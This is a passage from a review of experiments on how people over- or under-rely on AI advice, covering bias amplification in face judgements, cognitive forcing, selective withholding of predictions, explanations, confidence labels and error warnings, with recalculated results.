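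When the advice was wrong, the fitted models suggest that people needed less evidence to agree than to disagree, whether the advice came from a person or a machine. van Maanen and colleagues interpret this as a preference for agreeing that people had before they looked at the evidence, and estimate that it was 5 to 30 times as large as the difference between advisers. But when the advice was right, the preference almost disappeared in the first experiment and reversed in the second, where people needed more evidence to agree. People could not have known whether the advice was right before they looked, so a preference they already had should have been similar in both cases. The researchers note that evidence thresholds are hard to estimate when decisions are easy, which could explain why the preference was small when the advice was right but does not obviously explain why it reversed.

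The participants also had good reason to be careful. The advice was wrong more than a third of the time, and the researchers had chosen the fractures that were easiest to see. A radiologist judging a faint shadow with the help of a 95% accurate system might respond differently.

### Learning a machine's bias

In the first experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), a machine influenced participants far more than other people did. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an AI on these answers, and it chose "more sad" about 65% of the time.

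The AI exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When a program can't predict individual answers well, it can still be right slightly more than half the time by favouring the more common one. The researchers confirmed this by training the AI on two sets of answers with the same 3-point bias. It reproduced the bias exactly when the answers were accurate, but chose "more sad" every time when they were random.

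New participants judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. They had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the AI. While working with it, they chose "more sad" in an average of 56.3% of their first answers, and in 61.4% in the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the AI's judgement of the same faces, so they had picked up its bias rather than copied its answers. A separate group who saw other people's answers showed no significant change.

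The AI and the human advisers differed in both their answers and their labels, so Glickman and Sharot ran two more groups with the labels swapped.

| Real source of the answers | Label | Changed their answer when the adviser disagreed | Increase in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Another person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
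| People | Another person | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

Whether people changed an answer depended more on its label than on its actual source. Participants switched almost three times as often when other people's answers were labelled as AI, which is good evidence of deference to machines. The actual source had more effect on the bias participants learned. Even when labelled as human, the AI's answers shifted people's judgement more than real human answers did.

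Glickman and Sharot attribute the second effect to the AI's stronger and more consistent bias. Suppose someone sees an adviser judge 100 faces, half of them happy and half sad. An unbiased adviser would say "sad" 50 times, give or take 5. Saying it 65 times would clearly stand out, but an unbiased adviser could easily say it 55 times, so a bias that small is harder for people to learn.

Participants had an understandable but weak reason to defer to the AI. The researchers had described it as trained for the task, whereas the human adviser was just another participant. But the AI was right 66% of the time, only slightly more often than the people it had learned from, who were right 63% of the time. This fits the explanation that workers misjudge how informative advice is.

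People also seem to be bad at noticing this kind of influence. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated the share of dots moving to the right, with help from three algorithms. One was always accurate and another overestimated by about 25 percentage points. Participants said the accurate one had influenced them more, but the researchers found that both had influenced them equally. The experiment had no human adviser, so people might be just as bad at noticing a colleague's influence.

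### How much of the effect belongs to machines

The experiments that swapped labels suggest that AI advice would keep roughly between a third and all of its influence if people thought it came from a person. In the three tasks in the appreciation table, people gave advice labelled as human between 57% and 68% of the weight they gave the same advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. With the faces, they changed their answers between a third and a half as often when the label named a person. With the X-rays in the first experiment, they agreed with the advice equally often under either label.

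The estimate depends heavily on which human the machine is compared with. The machine had the greatest advantage over a single untrained participant and none over trained radiologists. The luggage-scanning study, which described both the human and the machine adviser as experts, found only weak evidence of a difference in how often people accepted bad advice. A hospital that replaced its AI with an equally accurate expert colleague would therefore have little reason to expect its radiologists to reject wrong advice much more often.

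The AI's consistent bias is a separate problem, because its answers shifted people's judgement even when they thought a person had given them. Telling workers that machines make mistakes might make them defer less to answers labelled as AI, but it would not correct a biased system's answers.

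## Interface designs that change when advice appears and how much effort it asks

Besides warning workers that machines make mistakes, designers have tried changing what the screen shows and when. Some designs withhold the advice until the worker has looked at the case, some hide the advice most likely to mislead, and others mark a decision as important without recommending anything.

The three explanations lead to different expectations about which designs will help. If workers err because they examine too little of the evidence, any step that makes them examine more should help. If advice changes how they weigh the evidence, having them form an opinion before they see the advice should help. If they misjudge how much the advice tells them, hiding the least reliable advice should help.

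### Answering first, waiting or asking

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes the user think before accepting advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and gave reasons for it.

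Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. With the first forcing design, participants entered their own choice before the suggestion appeared and could then change that choice. With the second, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. With the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate in the meal and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little, so anyone who examined the meal had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

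| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and right replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its advice picked the right ingredient 41 percentage points less often than those without AI. Forcing designs narrowed this gap by 19 points. On the complete swap, they reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

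Part of the remaining overreliance may have been sensible. People working alone found the right ingredient 42% of the time, so a participant who knew the AI's record had good reason to prefer its answer. Giving people time to form their own opinion helps less when that opinion is usually worse than the advice.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs. The first explanation would predict this, because all three give people a reason or a chance to look at the meal. But each design had only about 47 users on average, too few to detect a modest advantage for answering first.

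### What forcing costs

The forcing designs improved people's answers when the advice was wrong but didn't improve their overall results, so people must have done slightly worse when the advice was right. By subtraction, they picked the right ingredient in about 72% of the questions with correct advice when it appeared immediately, and in about 67% with forcing.

If both differences carried over to other systems, forcing would add 19 correct answers for every 100 wrong suggestions and lose 5 for every 100 right ones. It would then increase the total number of correct answers only if the AI was less than about 79% accurate. That cut-off is rough, because a change of one point in the averages would move it a lot. But forcing would help less as the AI became more accurate, because there would be fewer errors to prevent and more good advice to obstruct.

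The time spent waiting is easier to work out. A clerk who handles 200 cases a day and waits 30 seconds for each piece of advice waits 100 minutes. If the AI is wrong in 10 of those cases, and the wait cuts the share of wrong suggestions she follows from 64% to 48%, she avoids 1.6 errors a day, or about one for every hour of waiting. A hospital might accept an hour of waiting to avoid a missed cancer, but few employers would accept it to avoid an error in an expense claim. Some of that time is still useful if she spends it studying the cases.

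Users' dislike of forcing was weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. Asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, participants gave forcing 3.62 and immediate advice 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. They found forcing more complex (2.95 versus 2.64).

People who liked and trusted a design more did worse with it when the AI was wrong. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across many kinds of tasks. If an employer lets staff choose the interface they find most pleasant, they may therefore pick the one that lets the most errors through.

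### Who benefits from being made to think

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, how much a person enjoys demanding mental work, and split participants in half by their scores on a short questionnaire. In the upper half, forcing cut the share of wrong ingredient suggestions that people followed from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, the share fell from 50% to 37%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

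The researchers worry that forcing widens the gap between the two groups, because it mostly helps people who already do better. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right ingredients by 21 points in the upper half and 17 in the lower half, both significant gains. The lower half showed no clear benefit on the complete swap alone, and a significant result in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ.

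The people who enjoyed thinking also liked the forcing designs least. Their trust and preference ratings both fell by about 0.3 points, while the other group's hardly changed. Perhaps the people who enjoyed thinking would have thought about the meal anyway and resented the extra step.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, published in 2025, describes a milder way to demand effort, in which the interface gives part of the AI's reasoning and leaves the user to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. This result may not extend to tasks such as reading medical scans, where users can't check the AI's advice as quickly as they can add up the distances along a path.

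### Advice on request

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, a task that border officers and shop assistants do. They received advice from a working face-recognition program that was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the program's answer immediately for half of the pairs and could press a key to see it for the other half. They pressed the key for about 27% of those pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same either way. When the program was right, they did slightly worse with advice on request, because they sometimes made mistakes without asking for help. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better with advice on request, but the difference was not significant.

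People agreed more often with advice they had requested than with advice that appeared automatically. They probably asked about the pairs they found hardest, where they had little evidence of their own to weigh against the advice, so the difference may not mean that asking makes people more trusting. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to grant some requests and refuse others at random.

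In the second experiment, all 77 people saw the program's answer, and pressing the key revealed only a score for how similar the faces were. This time, people agreed with the program less often after pressing the key, presumably because they pressed it when they already doubted the answer. Providing the score on request did not improve accuracy either.

### Advice only after a conflicting answer

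In the third experiment, each of 86 participants judged one set of pairs without advice. The program's answer appeared only when it contradicted theirs, and they then decided again. Of the other two sets, one came with immediate advice and one with none.

The second explanation supports this design because people make their first judgement without the program's influence. The design also saves effort, since people had to reconsider only about 15% of the pairs. But these percentages, calculated from the paper's figures, show that it is easy to misread how often people followed the program.

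| | Advice at once | Conflict-only design, where advice appeared | Conflict-only design, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the program when it was right | 94% | 59% | 96% |
| Final answer agreed with the program when it was wrong | 28% | 16% | 38% |

The middle column leaves out decisions in which the participant's first answer matched the program's, so comparing the first two columns can wrongly suggest that the conflict-only design makes people resist both good and bad advice. Participants made 258 decisions about pairs that the program got wrong. In 66 of them, they made the same mistake on their own and saw no advice. In the other 192, they saw the wrong advice and switched to it 31 times. The raw rate is therefore 31 in 192, or 16%, but it rises to 97 in 258, or 38%, when the matching first answers are included.

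The 38% doesn't measure harm either, because people made those 66 mistakes without seeing the advice. Wrong advice misled people in the strict sense at most 31 times, or in 12% of the 258 decisions. With immediate advice, 28% of answers to such pairs were wrong, but some of these people would also have been wrong alone. If their unaided error rate would have been the same as in the conflict-only set (26%), immediate advice added only about 3 points of error. This comparison is rough because each person saw only three such pairs per design, but it gives no sign that the conflict-only design protects people better.

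People accepted correct advice more often with the conflict-only design, rejecting it on 4.0% of all pairs, compared with 5.6% when advice appeared immediately. Their final answers were right 93.2% of the time, slightly above the program's 92.5% but not significantly better than with immediate advice. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. That fits the advice-on-request experiment, but their totals for the conflict-only design show the opposite.

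The program's advice also deserves less trust when it contradicts the participant. It was right on 92.5% of all pairs but on only 64% of those conflicts, because most of its right answers were on pairs that people also got right. Someone who saw its advice only in conflicts and assumed the usual accuracy would switch too readily. The participants switched 44% of the time, gaining about 200 correct answers and losing 31. Those who were right to switch were no more confident than those who ended up wrong.

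### Hiding the advice most likely to mislead

Another design removes the AI's suggestion in cases where it tends to do more harm than good. The third explanation gives the clearest reason to expect this to help, since the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did worse when the AI was uncertain.

In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in 200 MRI cases, once with an AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4% and cut their average reading time from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds. With its help, they were also more accurate than the AI alone, which was right in about 91% of cases.

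In 132 of the 290 remaining errors, the clinician had judged the case correctly alone but got it wrong when shown a wrong AI diagnosis. Wang and colleagues attribute these errors, 45.5% of the total, to automation bias. But about 64 times, clinicians who had been wrong alone gave the right diagnosis despite wrong advice. As in the pathology study, some answers would have changed on a second reading anyway, and without any influence from the AI, the two kinds of change should roughly balance. The net increase is about 68 errors, or roughly a quarter of the 290. In interviews, however, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

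The researchers then used the data to find the range in which AI outputs were more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. They estimated that hiding the advice in this range would reduce the misleading cases by 41.7%. They calculated this by replacing the aided diagnoses in that range with the same clinicians' unaided ones, and no clinician used such a system. They also chose the range using the same decisions they tested it on. Both steps could make the benefit look larger than it would be in a clinic.

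### When clinicians know the AI has held back

The simulation assumes that a clinician who sees no advice behaves like one who has no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who read case histories of hospital patients struggling to breathe. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, several of these or none, and each condition needed its own treatment. An AI scored each condition from 0 to 100. For half the clinicians, the researchers replaced the wrong scores and a few right ones with a message that the model "defers to you".

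The figures below cover only the conditions that the researchers had marked for withholding.

| | No AI | All scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Did not give a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Gave a treatment the patient did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores brought unnecessary treatment back to the level seen without AI, but clinicians still missed needed treatments as often as when the AI showed wrong advice. They may have taken the missing pneumonia score to mean that pneumonia was unlikely, or the remaining scores may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Either way, the design turned some commission errors into omission errors. Jabbour and colleagues note that a missed treatment may be more dangerous for these patients than an unnecessary one.

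A brief instruction was not enough, even though the clinicians had ticked a box confirming that a withheld score was not advice either way and that they should decide for themselves. Those who had used such software at work returned to their unaided accuracy, while the others recovered only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. More practice might help, but the experienced users were also more often physicians and tended to be older, which could explain the difference instead.

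Even the partial recovery is uncertain. The researchers compared each group with the unaided cases but didn't compare the groups with each other, so the rise from 50% to 55% could be chance. They also used the correct diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, which no hospital can do. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, propose using a second model to decide when to withhold the first one's predictions. They are particularly concerned about predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients. The second model will also make mistakes, letting wrong predictions through or hiding right ones.

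### Marking a decision without recommending one

An alert can tell a nurse that a patient's vital signs are getting worse without naming a treatment. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, in an article first published by the business school INSEAD, call this an attention signal. An action signal also recommends what to do. The first explanation supports using attention signals, because they direct people to the evidence without giving them an answer to accept.

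The researchers compared two kinds of signal with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. At certain critical moments, players saw the best move (an action signal), only a notice that the position was critical (an attention signal), or nothing. Both signals improved play over whole games. Action signals helped more at the moment they appeared, but players made more mistakes and took longer to decide in the following moves. After attention signals, players' following moves were stronger.

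Poulidis and colleagues think that the recommended moves interrupted the players' thinking and reduced their effort. The slower play suggests another cause. A strong move that a player would not have found herself may leave her in a position she doesn't understand, so she needs more time to work out what to do next. If so, the result may apply more to some jobs than to others. A doctor who follows a recommended treatment also has to manage what comes next. A loan officer, one of the researchers' own examples, starts afresh with each application, so her decisions may suffer less when the recommendations stop.

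Attention signals leave more work to the user than action signals because they give a notice without recommending a move. Strong players got over 70% of the benefit of an action signal from the notice alone, while weaker players gained less and often needed the move itself. The notices also take time to act on, and a pilot about to collide with another aircraft doesn't have that time.

The advice in this experiment was highly accurate, so the experiment can't show whether attention signals reduce overreliance on wrong advice. The signals do rule out one commission error, taking a wrongly recommended action, because they don't recommend any action. But they may increase omission errors if people learn to expect that anything important will be marked. The mammogram readers described by AuntMinnie found far fewer cancers when the AI wrongly indicated that there was none. A system that only marks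 places to look would carry the same risk whenever it failed to mark something important.

### Interfaces that respond to the user's trust

Unlike the designs above, the interface in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) adapts to how much each user trusts the AI. Participants answered each question alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the interface gave reasons to believe the next piece of advice. If it was above 8, the interface gave reasons the next piece of advice might be wrong or, in a separate test, made participants wait 10 seconds before answering.

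The design is based on the attention model, in which people check less as their trust grows, and on the idea that people misjudge how reliable an AI is. Doctors' behaviour varied with how much they said they trusted the AI. Those who disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis switched to it 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct AI diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

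For users with high trust, reasons against the advice reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. For those with low trust, reasons in favour reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%. Giving the same reasons every time worked less well and sometimes did harm, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

The pause after the advice also reduced overreliance when lay people answered science questions, which supports the results of Buçinca and colleagues. The pause adds time only when trust is high. A 10-second message that the AI was thinking, shown before the advice to people with low trust, did not help. They had already given an answer and had nothing new to consider while they waited.

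The gains may be smaller than they look. Each version of the interface had only 20 doctors or 30 lay people. Srinivasan and Thomason also compared only moments of high or low trust, and the interface affected who reached those moments, so random assignment does less than usual to make the groups comparable. For instance, if reasons against the advice made some people less trusting, their later decisions would not count in the high-trust group.

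The interface also adjusts to how much someone trusts the AI, regardless of whether the advice is right, so a doctor who has good reason to trust an excellent system will still have to read arguments against its correct diagnoses. This requires measuring her trust. Participants rated their trust after every question, when they had just learned the right answer, but most workers never find out that quickly. When the researchers tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, none of their methods was accurate enough. An employer would have to keep asking staff for ratings, and they might soon discover that they can avoid a 10-second pause by rating their trust at 8 instead of 9.

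## Interface designs that change what the advice says

Designers can also change the content of the advice rather than its timing, by adding the AI's reasons, its confidence, a warning about its mistakes or more of the underlying data. Each addition may improve workers' ability to tell right advice from wrong (their sensitivity) or only change how often they agree with the advice (their response bias).

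Overall accuracy can't show which of the two has happened. Suppose a designer gives the worker in the earlier 1,000-case example either reasons that sound convincing whether or not the AI is right, or reasons whose flaws are easy to see.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Correct decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | 895 |
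| Convincing reasons | 98% | 75% | 1.38 | 907 |
| Easily checked reasons | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | 915 |

Both kinds of reasons raise the total. Convincing reasons do so by making the worker agree with nearly every recommendation, which helps because the AI is right nine times in ten. But the worker now catches only 25 of the 100 wrong recommendations, down from 40.

### Why reasons can make wrong advice more convincing

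Most experiments have not found that explanations lead workers to distrust a badly argued conclusion, which is the usual argument for providing them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research in which explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. When people and the AI were about equally accurate, explanations seemed to increase agreement with both right and wrong advice. Some researchers think that any explanation makes an AI look more competent, and others that it anchors people to the AI's answer. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

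Experienced people may be persuaded too. In a recent experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington, 228 experienced evaluators judged nearly 50 entries to an innovation competition. They worked without AI, with only a language model's recommendation to pass or reject, or with the recommendation and a written rationale, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. The rationale could make a recommendation more persuasive without making the decision more accurate. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that people may decide worse with reasons than with a recommendation alone. However, four human experts determined which decisions counted as correct, and experts can disagree about which inventions are promising, so some "wrong" recommendations may have been defensible.

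A flawed explanation may be most persuasive when the worker shares the AI's mistaken belief. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), people preferred explanations that matched what they already believed. For example, when the AI was judging loan applications, they liked reasons based on income or employment. But the study measured which explanations people liked, and they might still reject advice even if they like its explanation.

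Giving reasons for a recommendation can also make people less likely to agree with it. Sara Brown of MIT Sloan describes research suggesting that people who can see how an algorithm works may be more inclined to second-guess it. Second-guessing improves their decisions only if they do it more often when the algorithm is wrong than when it is right.

### Reasons that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations failed in many experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. If a question is about a passage of text, for example, reading the AI's written argument may take as long as reading the passage, so people who would have skipped the passage will probably skip the argument too. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier.

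They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people working alone got right in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

Tracing the highlighted route saves little time in a small maze, where solving might take 6 seconds and tracing 4. In a large maze, solving might take 60 seconds and tracing 15, so the route saves 45 seconds instead of 2. As these examples suggest, the highlighted route in the first study, with 340 people, made no difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. The researchers had also expected the route to help in mazes of 25 by 25, but it did not.

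In the largest mazes, people who were shown the route also got more answers right overall. This suggests they were better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, because the AI was usually right and disagreeing with it more often across the board would have lowered their accuracy. The researchers had not planned the accuracy comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the fall in overreliance.

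In later studies, explanations reduced overreliance more when they took less effort to check. For example, a line drawn through a maze is easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right". Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance, though the bonus in the experiment on emissions figures did not.

Most explanations at work are harder to check than a line through a maze. A loan officer who reads that an applicant is risky because of "unstable income" can't see at a glance whether the conclusion follows. Every wrong answer in the maze experiment also came with a visible error, whereas a language model can write a fluent argument for a false conclusion. According to *Persuasion Bombing*, an article that Harvard summarises, a chatbot may produce more arguments for an answer when professionals question it, so asking for reasons can expose them to more persuasion.

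### Readers who looked back at the X-ray

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a checkable explanation on a medical task in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. Their 56 participants were medical students on clinical placements, resident physicians and attending physicians. Each judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) while seeing a recommendation that was right on 18 and wrong on 6.

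Half of the participants could open a card that listed where to look and what signs to look for, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. The card gave no confidence score and highlighted nothing on the image, so participants had to return to the X-ray to use the card. Special glasses tracked their eye movements.

| When the recommendation was wrong | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
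| Eye movements between the recommendation and the X-ray | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Time looking at the X-ray | 4.3 s | 5.1 s |
| Accepted the advice with no recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The card made readers look at the X-ray for longer, and the increase was greater when the advice was wrong than when it was right, so something in the X-ray must have made them look again. They looked longer because they took longer over the whole decision. The share of their time spent on the image was about the same with or without the card.

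The improvement in decisions was small. Each group made 168 decisions about wrong recommendations. Based on the percentages, the group with the card correctly rejected 95 and the group without it rejected 86. Han and colleagues do not treat the difference of nine as evidence of better diagnosis. They don't report enough to show whether the card also changed how often readers accepted correct advice, so its effect on sensitivity is unknown.

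The drop in unchecked acceptance is also hard to interpret, because opening the card counted as a check and only one group had a card. Zooming in on the X-ray counted for both groups, but looking at it without zooming did not. The researchers also judged the recommendations against labels from a public collection of X-rays instead of making new diagnoses. If some labels were wrong, some readers who seemed to accept bad advice may have been right.

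Even with the card, readers accepted more than two in five of the wrong recommendations. If they erred mainly because they failed to look, looking longer should have prevented more errors, though an extra 0.9 seconds may be too little to test this fairly.

### Loan decisions made without the reasons

An explanation can't help people who choose not to read it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that the 2,512 participants reviewed pairs of requests from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. In each pair, the AI estimated one borrower's chance of default at below 10% and the other's at above 90%. Participants could read the AI's reasons before deciding whether to follow it or override it by approving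 both loans.

When the reasons showed that the AI penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override its prediction. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment tended to ask for the prediction and avoid the reasons. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, in which people avoid learning something that would make a profitable choice uncomfortable.

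They might also have skipped the reasons to save time, since such extreme predictions left little doubt about which loan would pay. But people avoided the explanations less when Chan described them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. People who only wanted to save time should have skipped those explanations too.

A prediction in this experiment could be accurate about repayment and still be unfair to the borrower, so overriding the AI did not necessarily correct an error. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations help people recognise wrong predictions. It does suggest that people avoid checking for reasons other than the time and concentration it takes. A loan officer who would prefer not to know what an explanation says would not open it just because it was shorter or clearer. An employer could require staff to open the explanation, or change a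 pay scheme that lets them earn more by not knowing what it says.

### Showing the AI's calculations or its confidence

An interface can show how the AI reached its answer, how sure it is, or both. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested the two separately with 131 undergraduates. In each of 200 simulated missions, participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or pick the other vehicle, and then learned the right answer.

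Each participant did half of the missions with a basic display and half with one that also showed the program's calculations. If the program had left out the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart, so a participant could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map. Some correct recommendations also contained harmless errors, so participants could not simply reject all advice that contained an error.

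About half of the participants also saw a confidence label with each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, and the labels were accurate.

| | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 86% | 72% | 1.81 | −0.25 |
| Calculations shown | 91% | 73% | 2.15 | −0.39 |
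| No confidence labels | 88% | 73% | 1.99 | −0.31 |
| Confidence labels | 89% | 72% | 1.98 | −0.33 |
| Labelled "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 |
| Labelled "highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 |

The calculations improved participants' sensitivity and sped up correct decisions by about a second. But participants did not reject wrong advice more often, because they also became more inclined to agree. If their response bias had stayed at −0.25, the gain in sensitivity would have raised correct rejections by about 5 points.

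The stronger lean toward agreeing was reasonable for someone trying to get the most answers right. Three in four recommendations were right, so the best response bias would have been about −0.5, and participants still agreed less than they should have. But an employer who wanted staff to catch more of the program's errors would have gained nothing from the calculations. The benefit is also not guaranteed, since Tatasciore and colleagues cite another experiment in which more transparency reduced sensitivity and led people to reject less of the wrong advice.

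The confidence labels changed how often participants agreed with the advice but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. When the labels showed high confidence, participants accepted more right advice but also more wrong advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The labels contained useful information. The program labeled 20 of every 25 wrong recommendations as only somewhat confident, compared with 30 of every 75 right ones. But participants were already good enough at the task that the labels could add little. Someone who accepted all 50 highly confident recommendations without looking at the mission would have been right 45 times, compared with about 44 times for the participants. Labels might help more when workers can't judge the case well themselves, or when they use the labels to decide where to spend limited time.

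Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft showed less automation bias when they saw the system's confidence in each case than when they knew only its overall reliability. But a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right. Workers who assume low-confidence advice is wrong will replace some overreliance with underreliance.

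### Warnings about the AI's errors

A warning is easier to provide than an explanation, since one sentence can cover every recommendation. But it doesn't identify which recommendations are wrong, so it can improve sensitivity only by making workers look for the errors.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested warnings on 93 people, most of them students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants used a dashboard to pick the best five of ten applicants. The dashboard's AI had overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise an Austrian degree title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

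One group read basic instructions. A second group also read an explanation of how the AI worked, a warning that similar systems made errors, and an instruction to check everything relevant. A third group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
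| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Time on interview transcripts, second job | 15 s | 32 s | 18 s |
| Correct applicants out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct applicants out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decision quality (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

People who read the warning did more of some kinds of checking and thought they had decided better, but they did not choose significantly better applicants. Everyone averaged more than four out of five, which left little room for improvement. The researchers compared many measures of checking and found a clear difference in only a few, and the instruction to check could have caused those differences even without the warning.

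People who checked more did choose better applicants. As with the medical students, though, this may be because more careful people both check more and choose better. The warned group felt better about their decisions, which were about as good as anyone else's, so participants' satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy here.

Stressing responsibility did not significantly affect participants' checking or their choices, although this group reported feeling more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people performed better when they were held responsible for how they decided, but not when they were held responsible for the outcome. Participants in all three groups may also have expected the researchers to evaluate them, which would have made the groups less different from one another. A recruiter who could lose her job over a bad decision might respond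 differently.

### Warnings in a cell-classification task

Vicente and Matute used a task that people rarely get wrong on their own. Participants looked at images of dark and light cells and diagnosed a fictional disease according to which colour was more common. They first classified 60 images with help from a supposed AI, which was wrong on all ten images with one mix of colours and right on the other 50. Then they classified 25 images without it.

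In the first experiment, one group was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another was told that 80% were correct, and a third was given no figure. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment also included people who read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows how often participants misclassified the mix of colours that the AI always got wrong.

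| | People in the experiment | With the AI | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no figure | 175 | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1, "80% correct" | | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1, "20% wrong" | | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2, no warning | 198 | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 2, warning | | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 3, no warning | 243 | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3, warning | | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3, never assisted | | 4% | 6% |

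In the first experiment, "20% wrong" seemed to work better than "80% correct", but the difference between those two groups was not significant. The "20% wrong" group did clearly better than people who saw no figure, but only in the second half of the assisted images. The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment but made little difference in the third while the AI was on. Nobody knows why these two nearly identical experiments gave such different results, so for now employers can't count on a single message at the start.

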